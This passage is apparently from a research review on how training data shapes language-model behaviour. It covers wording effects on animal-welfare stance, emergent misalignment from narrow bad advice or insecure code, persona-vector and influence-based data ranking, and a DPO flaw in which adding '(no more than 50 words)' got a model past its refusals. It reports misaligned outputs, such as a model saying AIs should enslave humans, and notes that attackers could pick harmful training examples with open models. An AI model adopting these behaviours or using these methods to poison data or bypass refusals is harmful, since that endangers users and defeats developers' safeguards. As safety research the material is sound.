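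After training on the confident passages, Llama's score was 0.688, so the tokens of the pro-animal answers were about 2.0 times as probable as those of the alternatives. After training on the tentative passages, the score was 0.496, and the tokens of the pro-animal answers were still clearly more probable, by a factor of about 1.6.

On Llama, every effect except that of first-person wording is statistically significant, and all nine would remain significant after a strict correction for running ten tests. On Mistral, the effects of certainty, emotion words and evaluative claims are not significant even without a correction. The effect of moral vocabulary has a p-value of 0.049, so it would not be significant after a correction.

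Certainty had less than a tenth of the effect on Mistral that it had on the smaller model, but severe harm had a slightly larger effect on Mistral, and references to the present moment had the same effect on both. The positive effects were therefore not uniformly weaker on Mistral, although Brazilek and Dunn describe them that way. They suggest that 100 passages are barely enough to change a larger model, but a difference in size alone can't explain why certainty lost most of its effect while the other two features didn't weaken.

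### The same idea in two sets of passages

The p-values come from repeated runs on the same passages and the same 50 items, so they are evidence that the effects are stable across random seeds, but not that another 100 confident passages would have the same effect. The certainty pairs and the hedging pairs provide a partial check of this because they test almost the same thing, comparing confident sentences with tentative ones about the same events.

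| Training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.774 | 0.594 |
| Confident, from the certainty pairs | 0.688 | 0.610 |
| Tentative, from the certainty pairs | 0.496 | 0.597 |
| Confident, from the hedging pairs | 0.805 | 0.680 |
| Tentative, from the hedging pairs | 0.663 | 0.584 |

Confident wording led to a higher score in both sets and on both models, which is decent evidence that assertiveness matters. But on Llama, the two confident sets differ by 0.117 and the two tentative sets by 0.167, which is about as large as the effects of confidence itself (0.192 and 0.142). Other properties of the passages must therefore matter about as much as confidence, and the study doesn't identify them.

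### Why MAGIC and perplexity failed

Brazilek and Dunn turned to the 50 choices only after two other methods had failed. They first used MAGIC to estimate each passage's influence on questions about animals. As they increased the data from 100 pairs to 1,000, the estimated effects of wording shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the data. The retraining checks, which had worked perfectly in the Wikipedia study, became unstable.

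They attribute the failure to how similar the passages are. Two passages that differ in a few words have nearly the same gradient and so nearly the same influence. If one lowers the loss on a question by 0.0030 and the other by 0.0031, but a different training order changes each figure by 0.0005, a single run will often rank them wrongly. Since MAGIC's scores apply to one run, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over many runs to learn how a training procedure behaves in general. This noise mattered less in the Wikipedia study, because an edit about hens and a passage about a battleship differ in almost everything, but the ranking of individual edits still changed from seed to seed.

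Noise may not be the whole explanation, though. Random errors partly cancel out over many pairs, so a real effect should have been clearer with 1,000 pairs than with 100. The effects shrank instead, which suggests that wording hardly changed what MAGIC was measuring. If MAGIC was measuring the loss on the questions, as in the Wikipedia study, that loss contained no stance that the wording could affect. MAGIC could instead estimate influence on the preference score directly, because the score varies smoothly with the parameters. Brazilek and Dunn report no such test, so it remains unclear whether MAGIC cannot handle matched pairs or whether they applied it to the wrong behaviour.

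Perplexity failed as a measure for a different reason. When the researchers trained models on each set of passages and measured perplexity on questions about animal welfare, moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. But the passages with moral vocabulary contained words such as "cruelty" where their counterparts had "protocol", and a model predicts a word better when it has just trained on it. When the researchers built 60 new pairs with nearly the same animal-welfare vocabulary in both passages, the differences in perplexity almost disappeared.

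The same objection applies to the 32% reduction in the Wikipedia study, which is also a difference in perplexity after training on text with more words about animals. That model had learned a vocabulary and a topic, but Brazilek and colleagues didn't test whether it had also come to favour the hens.

### Position or sentence style

Brazilek and Dunn explain their results by proposing that a model learns a position from text that asserts one, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. Their own examples don't fit this well. The confident passage about sensors asserts a fact, that an animal is in a ventilation shaft, rather than a moral view. The example of evaluative wording praises a crew member's quick work and doesn't mention the animal's interests. The narrative example describes a scene in which a worker opens a panel, looks inside and finds the animal, yet narrative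 had a positive effect.

The example for concrete description is also hard to explain this way. In one passage, a crew member feels cold steel and hears claws scraping. In the other, the crew member "perceived the animal's movement within the duct system". Neither passage takes a position, so the lack of a position can't explain why models trained on the sensory passages ended with lower scores.

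Sentence style is another possible explanation. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to be more declarative and the alternative answers more concessive, with a "but" in the middle. Training on flat declarative sentences may make declarative answers more probable on any topic, and training on hedged sentences may make them less probable. This would explain why confident claims about sensors had the largest effect on Llama.

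The sample items that Brazilek and Dunn published in a forum summary have other imbalances. In the item about octopuses, only the pro-animal answer contains "severe", "unethical" and "inhumane", so training on moral vocabulary could still make that answer more probable through the words alone. In an item about research on primates, the alternative answer concludes that medical benefits "override that morally required phase-out". Someone who thinks the research should continue would be unlikely to put it that way, and a model may assign the answer a low probability because of its phrasing.

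Awkwardly worded alternatives could also explain some of the preference that Llama and Mistral had before any fine-tuning, when each favoured the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 items. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that base models are already strongly disposed towards animal welfare. The models may be, but a model that only preferred natural sentences would also score well on items like the one about primates.

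Training on equally confident passages that defend octopus farms or battery cages would help show whether models learn the position or the sentence style. The preference score should fall if they learn the position and rise if they learn the style. These passages would probably also be more surprising than anything in the current data, because they contradict what the models appear to favour, so the experiment could test the effect of surprise too.

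The evidence that direct wording helps is stronger for facts than for moral opinions. Slocum and colleagues started with vague and inconsistent documents supporting a false fact and had Anthropic's Claude revise them in different ways. Models believed the fact more when the revised documents stated it clearly and directly, or when the documents agreed better with one another. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less. In a separate test on the final documents, it made no difference whether they named famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. But believing a false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, is different from holding a moral opinion, which the experiment didn't test.

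### Scores below the starting point

Most of the training runs on Llama lowered its preference score, including many on passages with features that Brazilek and Dunn classify as pro-animal. The score fell from 0.774 to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words, and to 0.485 after training on matching passages without them. The effect of +0.171 for emotion words is the difference between these two reduced scores, so it reflects a smaller drop rather than an increase. Moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm were the only pro-animal features that raised the score above its starting point.

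Most runs on Mistral ended at or slightly above the starting score of 0.594. Training on passages with moral vocabulary raised it to 0.753, the clearest gain on that model. Training on their counterparts, which discuss protocols and contamination risks without any moral vocabulary, gave a score only 0.073 lower, so it must have raised the score to about 0.680. More than half of the gain therefore occurred without moral vocabulary.

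In their summary, Brazilek and Dunn suggest that the loss on Llama occurred because the data was narrow. A model's preference comes from a large, varied pretraining corpus, and training on 100 short passages about one subject may replace part of that broad influence with a narrow one. They compare this with related work, which found that later training on helpfulness can weaken a compassionate stance.

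The explanation is plausible, but they report no run on short passages about an unrelated subject, such as plumbing. If 100 of those passages lowered Llama's score by as much, the loss would not be due to how the original passages describe animals. A more varied set of passages would also be a useful comparison. When Slocum and colleagues made their documents more diverse without changing the number, models answered direct questions about the implanted fact much as before, but used the fact much more in indirectly related tasks.

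### Two meanings of "concrete"

Concrete detail seems to help in one study and hurt in the other, but "concrete" means different things in each, and a passage can fit one definition without fitting the other. In the Wikipedia study, a concrete passage names a company, a promise and a year, such as a company's commitment on cage-free eggs for 2027. In the study of wording, a concrete passage describes what someone could see, hear or touch, such as the sound of claws on aluminium.

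The measures also differ. Names and dates in an edit can help a model predict a question about that company's policy, regardless of what the model would recommend. Sensory description lowered a score that measures a model's preference between two conclusions. The results on evaluation also seem to conflict, since scorecard ratings ranked low among the Wikipedia edits but evaluative wording raised the preference score on Llama by 0.164. They are compatible because a passage can be useless for predicting questions about a supermarket and still affect which conclusion a model prefers.

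The two studies are harder for advocates to combine. Brazilek and Dunn advise writers to use words such as "cruelty" and "unjust" and to avoid neutral description. Wikipedia's editors can't follow that advice, because the encyclopedia requires neutral language. In the comments on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, one reader objected that Wikipedia is not supposed to be a propaganda tool, and another warned that it prohibits recruiting editors to influence decisions. A defender of the project replied that the group uses trustworthy sources and neutral language and follows the rules. But if Brazilek and Dunn are right, such neutral edits are among the less effective ways to strengthen a model's stance on animal welfare, even if they teach it facts about eggs and supermarkets.

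## Wrong advice that makes a model broadly harmful

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in situations the examples never covered. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this effect emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% when they trained the newer GPT-4.1 instead.

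The same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on both the content of the answers and the intention a model perceives behind them.

Paulo and colleagues, at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, asked which bad examples cause most of the harm. Most of their experiments concern wrong career advice. They first ranked the examples by influence and then looked for what the influential ones had in common, whereas Brazilek and Dunn had chosen ten features of wording in advance and tested each one. Paulo and colleagues measured how harmful a model's answers were, rather than stance.

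### From judged answers to a ranking

Paulo and colleagues used incorrect advice about cars, careers and education as training data. It came from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), for which GPT-4o wrote 6,000 requests in each of several fields, along with correct and incorrect answers. Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 examples from each of these three fields and kept 100 from each for testing. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, which had already been through ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

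Qwen 3 32B scored the trained models' answers to the 44 test questions, and answers that scored below 3 out of 9 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned before it was trained on wrong advice, but more than 40% were misaligned afterwards.

The gradient of the behaviour is a sum of the answers' gradients, each weighted by the same score minus the mean for that question. Suppose that nine answers to "hey I feel bored" score 8 and a tenth, which recommends something dangerous, scores 1. The mean is 7.3, so each harmless answer gets a weight of 0.7 and the harmful one gets −6.3. Reversing the sign of the sum gives a direction that makes the harmful answer more probable and the harmless ones less probable. A training example ranks high if training on it pushes the parameters in that direction. If all ten answers were equally harmful, every weight would be zero and the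 question would contribute nothing.

Using the same questions for the ranking and the test could make the scores look better than they are. But scores computed from only 22 of the questions predicted misalignment on all 44 about as well. The rankings also carried over between types of question. For example, scores based on questions about the model's worldview still helped predict its answers about safety.

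### Removing a fifth of the data

Paulo and colleagues compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard uses only the text, with no information about OLMo. The table shows the results of retraining after removing 20% of the career advice (1,180 examples).

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
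| A random fifth | almost unchanged |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The most harmful fifth according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| The least harmful fifth according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Each trained model gave 440 answers, so a fall of five percentage points means about 22 fewer misaligned answers. That would be weak evidence from a single model, but the researchers trained 12 models for each condition. The influence scores also separated the examples better than WildGuard did on the other two data sets.

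WildGuard was at a disadvantage because it classed every training example as unsafe, so only its degree of certainty could distinguish them. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, it ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, although it removed fewer bad examples. A developer who can identify bad advice perfectly may therefore still not know which examples do the most damage.

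These results come from narrow data with a known fault. The forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes similar success with emergent misalignment, but for broad behaviours learned in ordinary SFT, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones.

### Training on a few hundred examples

When Paulo and colleagues trained on only 5% of the data, or 295 examples, the choice of examples made a much larger difference. The misalignment rate reached 60% with one selection and 20% with another. Even a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full data set. At 16 examples per update, 295 examples make about 18 updates, compared with 369 for the full set.

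Training once on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. But when the researchers repeated the most influential 1% until the model had received as many updates as in a full run, most of the effect returned. The least influential 1% barely raised the misalignment rate, however many times they repeated it.

The researchers also tested whether the scores only pick out a few extreme examples. They divided the data into ten equal bins by influence and trained on each separately. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the top bin raised misalignment by 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom bin lowered it by 20. Misalignment generally fell with influence across the whole range, though not at every step.

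An example's effect also depends on what else is in the training set. The 5% selection that caused the least misalignment still produced a rate of about 20%. If every example contributed a fixed amount and the misalignment rate were the average, the figures for removing a fifth would imply a rate of less than 10% for the least influential fifth on its own and about 65% for the most influential fifth. Mild bad advice seems to reduce misalignment when it is mixed with worse advice, but to cause some when a model is trained on nothing else.

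Part of the difference is in how well the examples teach the narrow task. Models trained on the full data gave misaligned answers to about 95% of held-out questions in the field they were trained on, compared with slightly under 80% for models trained on only the least influential fifth. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern across training runs, in which broad misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training data fell. Influential examples may therefore be ones that efficiently teach a model to give bad advice, with the broader harm following from that.

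### What the influential examples have in common

Neither the loss on an example nor its length was useful for identifying which examples caused misalignment. On all three data sets, removing the examples with the highest or lowest loss changed misalignment about as much as removing random ones. This is evidence against surprise as the main explanation, although the loss on a whole answer can fail to reveal a single improbable word, like the Outlandish keywords.

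The researchers then had a language model rate each example on five properties:

- how wrong the advice is
- how much harm it could do
- how vulnerable the user is
- how subtle the error is
- how confident the answer sounds

Ratings of overconfidence and clear wrongness correlated only moderately with influence. Misalignment varied less when the researchers chose training data by these ratings than when they chose it by influence score. They conclude that some other property, or a combination of several, may be responsible, but say they have no convincing hypothesis.

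The published examples make the correlation easier to understand. In one of the most influential, a customer service representative is told to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In another, a paralegal who wants to enter software development is advised to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years' experience asks for advanced training in agile methods and gets a link to a free beginners' course. In another, a business analyst who wants to move into sales gets the reasonable advice to practise pitches with friends.

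The wording also differs: six of the ten highly influential answers contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively", and none of the ten least influential do. "Might" appears in four of the least influential answers and in none of the highly influential ones. Twenty answers out of 5,900 are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the rating for overconfidence. They also fit Brazilek and Dunn's finding that confident wording gave a model a higher preference score than tentative wording did. The style of the prewritten test answers could explain that finding, but this explanation doesn't apply to Paulo and colleagues' study, where the models wrote the answers themselves. However, the judge in that study may rate bad advice more harshly when a model states it flatly.

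Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding about clearly wrong advice. They trained GPT-4o on obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to the same requests, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment. The grading could explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers discarded and replaced with new samples.

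Subtle errors can also be more dangerous than obvious ones. One user in the OpenAI data asks about nosebleeds after visits to the sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, while the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin before the sauna, even though aspirin thins the blood. Both answers are worded confidently. The beginners' course, by contrast, is hardly harmful. A scale from subtle to obvious doesn't distinguish the aspirin from the beginners' course, so "clear wrongness" may partly measure whether an answer is bad advice at all.

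The rubric doesn't rate intent, though Betley and colleagues' experiment with requested insecure code gives a reason to include it. Recommending a beginners' course to an expert could be an honest mistake, but telling someone to invent a career in espionage is less likely to be one. Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many characters in pretraining, and that training on wrong advice strengthens the malicious and sarcastic ones because they make such advice more probable. If so, the most influential examples should contain advice that a careless or malicious adviser is much more likely to give than a well-meaning one. Researchers could test this by adding a rating for apparent intent. Others have ranked similar data by how strongly it activates such characters inside the model, instead of by loss gradients.

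Other evidence suggests that the model's character does not change completely. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained models on insecure code and bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts. The more a prompt's internal representation in the original model resembled those of the training prompts, the more harmful the trained model's answers were. The rank correlation between harmfulness and the distance between these representations averaged −0.73. Models merely prompted to play an evil character showed no such trend. The correlation is for the best layer of each model, and the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, so a single answer is probably harder to predict.

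### Villain stories and chemistry questions

The form of an example affects how much harm it causes, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as small programming tasks, and turned insecure code into answers to requests for advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average difference of 52.5%.

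In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated features associated with harmful characters in four models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same material did. Unlike the originals, the generated pairs were in the form of a conversation and were worded by a model.

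Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the conversational form is the more important difference. They took chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. So human phrasing doesn't prevent the effect when the text consists of questions and answers.

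Since even the upvoted answers caused some misalignment, bad content can't be the only cause. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. They recommend treating such a figure as a baseline and attributing only the misalignment above it to harmful examples. The 5.9% is far below the 45% for career advice, though the two results come from different models and judges.

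All 5,900 examples in the career data are requests for advice with short replies, so their form can't explain the ranking within the data set. Their shared form may help explain why the data set as a whole has such a strong effect.

### Different models, different examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned, but the examples that mattered varied between models. On the advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance can explain only a small part of the variation between models.

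This limits how much any description of the text can explain. A rating for wrongness or confidence is the same whichever model trains on the example. If two models' rankings correlate negatively, a property that predicts one of them well must predict the other badly. A complete explanation would have to include something about the model, such as what it had already learned about careers or the style of its answers before the training. The loss, which measures how surprising an example is to a model, does vary between models, but it had little predictive value.

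Some of the disagreement may come from the test answers rather than the training examples. Each model's behaviour gradient depends on the answers it wrote, and one model may fail mostly by giving dangerous medical advice while another expresses contempt for people. Computing the gradient from the same answers for every model would show how much this matters.

These differences also affected the results of retraining. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, the gap between removing the least and the most influential fifth was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from a model in the same family were not consistently better. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, scores from the 14-billion-parameter version produced only half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did. An attacker who can't compute a commercial model's gradients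 could still use an open model to choose harmful examples, but those examples would be less effective.

Other studies found closer agreement between models, but on easier comparisons. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten data distributions. The losses of models with 57 million parameters on various tests closely tracked those of models with 760 million. This study compared whole corpora, in which the peculiarities of single examples average out. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that a model 7.5 times smaller than the target could identify toxic training text. Separating toxic from ordinary text resembles separating bad advice from good, and is probably easier than ranking thousands of pieces of bad advice.

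### Mostly questions about advice

The 44 test questions provide little evidence about a model's opinions. Wang and colleagues classify 16 of them as being about health or dangerous activities, such as whether one can go scuba diving without training, and only ten as being about opinions or preferences, including opinions about humans. A few of these ten cover what this reference would count as stances, including the model's political beliefs, its view of gender roles and whether humans should always control AI.

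OLMo gave misaligned answers most often to the questions about safety. A model that has learned to give bad career advice and then gives bad advice about diving has changed topic but is still doing the same task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of topic and task by training on harmful examples of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) in medicine, finance and sport. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. A rate of 45% on questions that mostly ask for advice therefore partly measures how well the training task carried over. OLMo also gave misaligned answers to questions about its worldview, though less often.

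The judge's instructions are another limitation because they had Qwen score how well an answer agreed with "human values". A model could switch from supporting a policy to opposing it and keep the same score if it stayed polite. Absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different judges and ways of applying the threshold, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticize the common practice of telling the judge that the model might be harmful. Paulo and colleagues left that sentence out in one test, and the scores hardly changed. Their comparisons between data sets are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same judge scored every model.

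*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) comes closer to measuring values by using a standard psychological questionnaire about moral principles such as care. Models that had become misaligned through training on trivia shifted towards the opposite of those principles, while models trained on code shifted less, and did so less consistently. This suggests that emergent misalignment can change values as well as advice, but the experiment compared whole data sets and not single examples.

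Paulo and colleagues also did not test contested examples. Hardly anyone, whatever their politics, would recommend a typewriting certificate as a way into the technology industry. The ranking method would work for contested material if researchers used the log-probability of questionnaire answers as the behaviour and included training examples on which groups of people disagree.

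## Ranking examples by the trait they activate inside the model

An influence score depends on the answers that researchers choose to represent a behaviour, and those answers also contain unrelated content. A malicious answer about revenge may also mention identity checks and free speech, so harmless training examples about the law can get high scores for malice. Several methods try to avoid this by representing the behaviour as a direction in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. Most tests of these methods measure malice, flattery or compliance with harmful requests, and only a few measure political stance.

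### A direction for malice

To find the direction for a trait, researchers instruct a model to show the trait in some answers and to avoid it in others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the usual formula. Write a(y) for the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of an answer y. The direction is

v = (mean of a(y) over answers with the trait) − (mean of a(y) over answers without it).

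Researchers call v a persona vector when it represents a character trait. For any other text y, the projection v · a(y) is a number that rises as the text's activations become more like those of the answers with the trait. The vector captures every average difference between the two sets of answers, which may include tone or length as well as malice.

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers can steer the model, which means adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes. In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly strengthened 28 of the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues tried. Another 24 were already strong and rose little. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, at five checkpoints of OLMo 3, steering with real persona vectors changed the traits 3 to 10 times as much as steering with control directions, which were either random or computed from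 shuffled labels.

The method fails if the model won't write the examples. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to answer when its instructions contained the word "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average. They instead got a working direction from a fine-tuned version of the same model.

### From one answer to a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combined such directions with influence functions. In the ordinary formula, f is often the log-probability of one test answer. They replaced it with the projection of the test answer's activations onto v:

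f(θ) = v · a(y; θ).

The direction v stays fixed, while the activations depend on the parameters θ. The formula becomes

influence of z on the trait = −∇(v · a(y; θ*))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A training example now scores high if giving it more weight would push the model's activations further along v while it processes the test answer. The words of that answer matter less, because the formula no longer measures how much an example would raise their probability. Kowal and colleagues still need test answers, so they generate them with the fine-tuned model and use either the top one or the top five, as rated for the trait by a judge model.

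Like ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence needs a gradient for every training example and an approximate inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive two faster scores from it in four steps.

1. Treat the Hessian as the identity matrix, which leaves the product of two gradients.
2. Use the chain rule to split each gradient at the chosen layer. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the training example's activations. The score is then −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g.
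3. Replace the matrix J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity, which leaves −v · g.
4. Replace −g, the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more probable, with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the answer y′ that the model would have written itself.

The result is the projection difference, a score that earlier work on persona vectors had already introduced:

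projection difference = v · [a(y) − a(y′)].

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the vector filter, v · a(y). (The paper drops the minus sign partway through, but the signs only agree if it stays.)

Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but their derivation gives no bound on the error. The matrix J_test J_trainᵀ describes how far a change learned from the training example carries over to the test answer. Replacing it with the identity assumes that the change carries over completely, whether the example is about politics or arithmetic.

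The two scores can rank examples differently. Suppose v represents flattery. Answer A flatters a user whom the model would have flattered anyway. Answer B flatters less, but the model would have been blunt with that user.

| | Projection of the training answer (vector filter) | Projection of the model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

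The vector filter ranks A first, although A would teach the model little, while the projection difference ranks B first. The projection difference resembles a measure of surprise that counts only differences along the trait, so unfamiliar chemical names would add little to it. When Kowal and colleagues ranked examples by their effect on flattery in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference worked best on two of four data sets. They suggest that comparing examples with the model's own answers helped because the model already flattered users somewhat before training.

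### Malicious opinions and wrong sums

In each of the four data sets, half the answers are harmless and half are harmful. Misaligned Opinions uses survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The harmless answer to that question says that an AI has no personal opinions and describes several views, while the harmful one cites invented leaked documents about a German plan to dominate Europe. The other three sets cover medical advice, computer code and school arithmetic (GSM8K), and their harmful answers contain dangerous advice, security flaws and wrong solutions, respectively.

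Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these sets, ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. A judge model scored the new models' answers on two 0-to-100 scales, malice (the paper's term is "evil") and flattery, neither of which measures stance.

Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full set. For insecure code, the malice score was about 1% after training on the full set and about 10% after training on the selected examples, according to a summary of *Concept Influence* from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where most of the team works.

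Any method that can tell the harmful half from the harmless half would produce some of that increase. The harmless half of the full set presumably dilutes the effect of the rest, while a well-chosen fifth may contain almost no harmless examples. A random sample from the harmful half would be a better comparison than the full set. In Misaligned Opinions, only the harmful answers take a position, so a ranking that merely detected whether an answer states an opinion would do very well.

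WildGuard, the classifier that Paulo and colleagues tested, reads only the text and also did well on a mixture of good and bad advice. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test in which reading the text worked better than any other method. The researchers mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and then, for each method, removed the half it ranked highest.

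| Ranking method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a direction fitted to separate answers with and without the trait) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

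The probe, a form of vector filter, did far better than EK-FAC. The ranking by change in activations also did better than EK-FAC even though it removed fewer risky examples, so the ones it removed were probably more damaging. But if the rest of the data is harmless, a developer who can describe the fault in words may not need to look inside the model.

The arithmetic set was the hardest for the fast methods. One wrong solution doubles 48 when it should halve it and concludes that a girl sold 144 hair clips instead of 72. The text doesn't sound malicious, and the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better but was less reliable than the methods that use gradients. The fast methods probably struggled because the identity matrix in the derivation leaves out how an example's effects spread to other questions. A wrong sum can make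 a model more malicious only through that spread.

### A question about revenge

Kowal and colleagues also compared the topics of the influential examples. They fine-tuned Qwen on Misaligned Opinions, then asked it how it would get revenge on someone who had hurt it deeply. The model recommended an illegal weapon and mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech laws.

They then grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. The top features for ordinary influence functions were about legal terms, tax relief and food. The top features for Concept Influence were about historical oppression and slavery, conspiracy theories, the apocalypse, crime and criticism of society. Almost all the influence of these themes came from the harmful half of the data.

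The contrast illustrates the problem with using a single answer, but it comes from one prompt, and we should expect a method that starts from a direction for malice to find dark themes. The retraining test is stronger evidence. When the researchers removed whole groups of examples by feature, malice changed more if Concept Influence had ranked the groups, especially when they removed between 25 and 80% of the data. The paper also reports that the top feature under Concept Influence had nearly 2,000 times the influence of the top feature under ordinary influence functions, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in activations and the other a change in the loss.

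### 57 seconds and 5% of the data

The fast methods save a great deal of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took

- 57 seconds with the vector filter
- 142 seconds with the projection difference, mostly because the model has to write its own answers
- 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence
- 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions

The last two figures don't include computing the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, 250,000 examples would take about four hours with the vector filter and more than three days with influence functions. The vector filter and the projection difference also need only the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

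For a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues used OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote and rated. About 2 to 3% of the collection is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on MTBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained only on the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked as least malicious, the MTBench score was still 67 and the malice score was 0.8.

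Cutting 95% of the data without losing capability is impressive, but the malice scores are all close to zero on a scale that runs to 100. Training on less data may also limit the rise in malice by itself. Comparing against a random 5% of the data would separate this effect from the benefit of the ranking.

### Preference pairs that taught compliance

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that developers had introduced by accident. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Adding instructions about length or format to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

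They found 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and only with the added instruction. For each, they subtracted the activations for the SFT model's answer from those for the DPO model's answer, and averaged the differences into one direction, v. They then scored all 378,000 preference pairs in the training data by

cosine similarity between v and a(y⁺) − a(y⁻),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. They computed all the activations with the SFT model, before DPO had changed it. The score suits DPO because the DPO gradient also depends on the difference between the two answers. It amounts to a value gap measured inside the model, although the value here is willingness to comply and not an opinion.

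Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78% but made the model slightly worse at arithmetic. At 30,000 pairs, the direction worked better than a gradient method and a language model judge, but both worked better than the direction when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the whole set with the direction cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

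An even larger reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four models, out of the 20 that had generated the data. This probably removed far more than 8% of the pairs, since it would have removed about 37% if all 20 models had contributed equally. The four models whose removal worked best were found with a variant of the score that compares each pair with the 150 prompts separately, so the average direction had missed some useful information.

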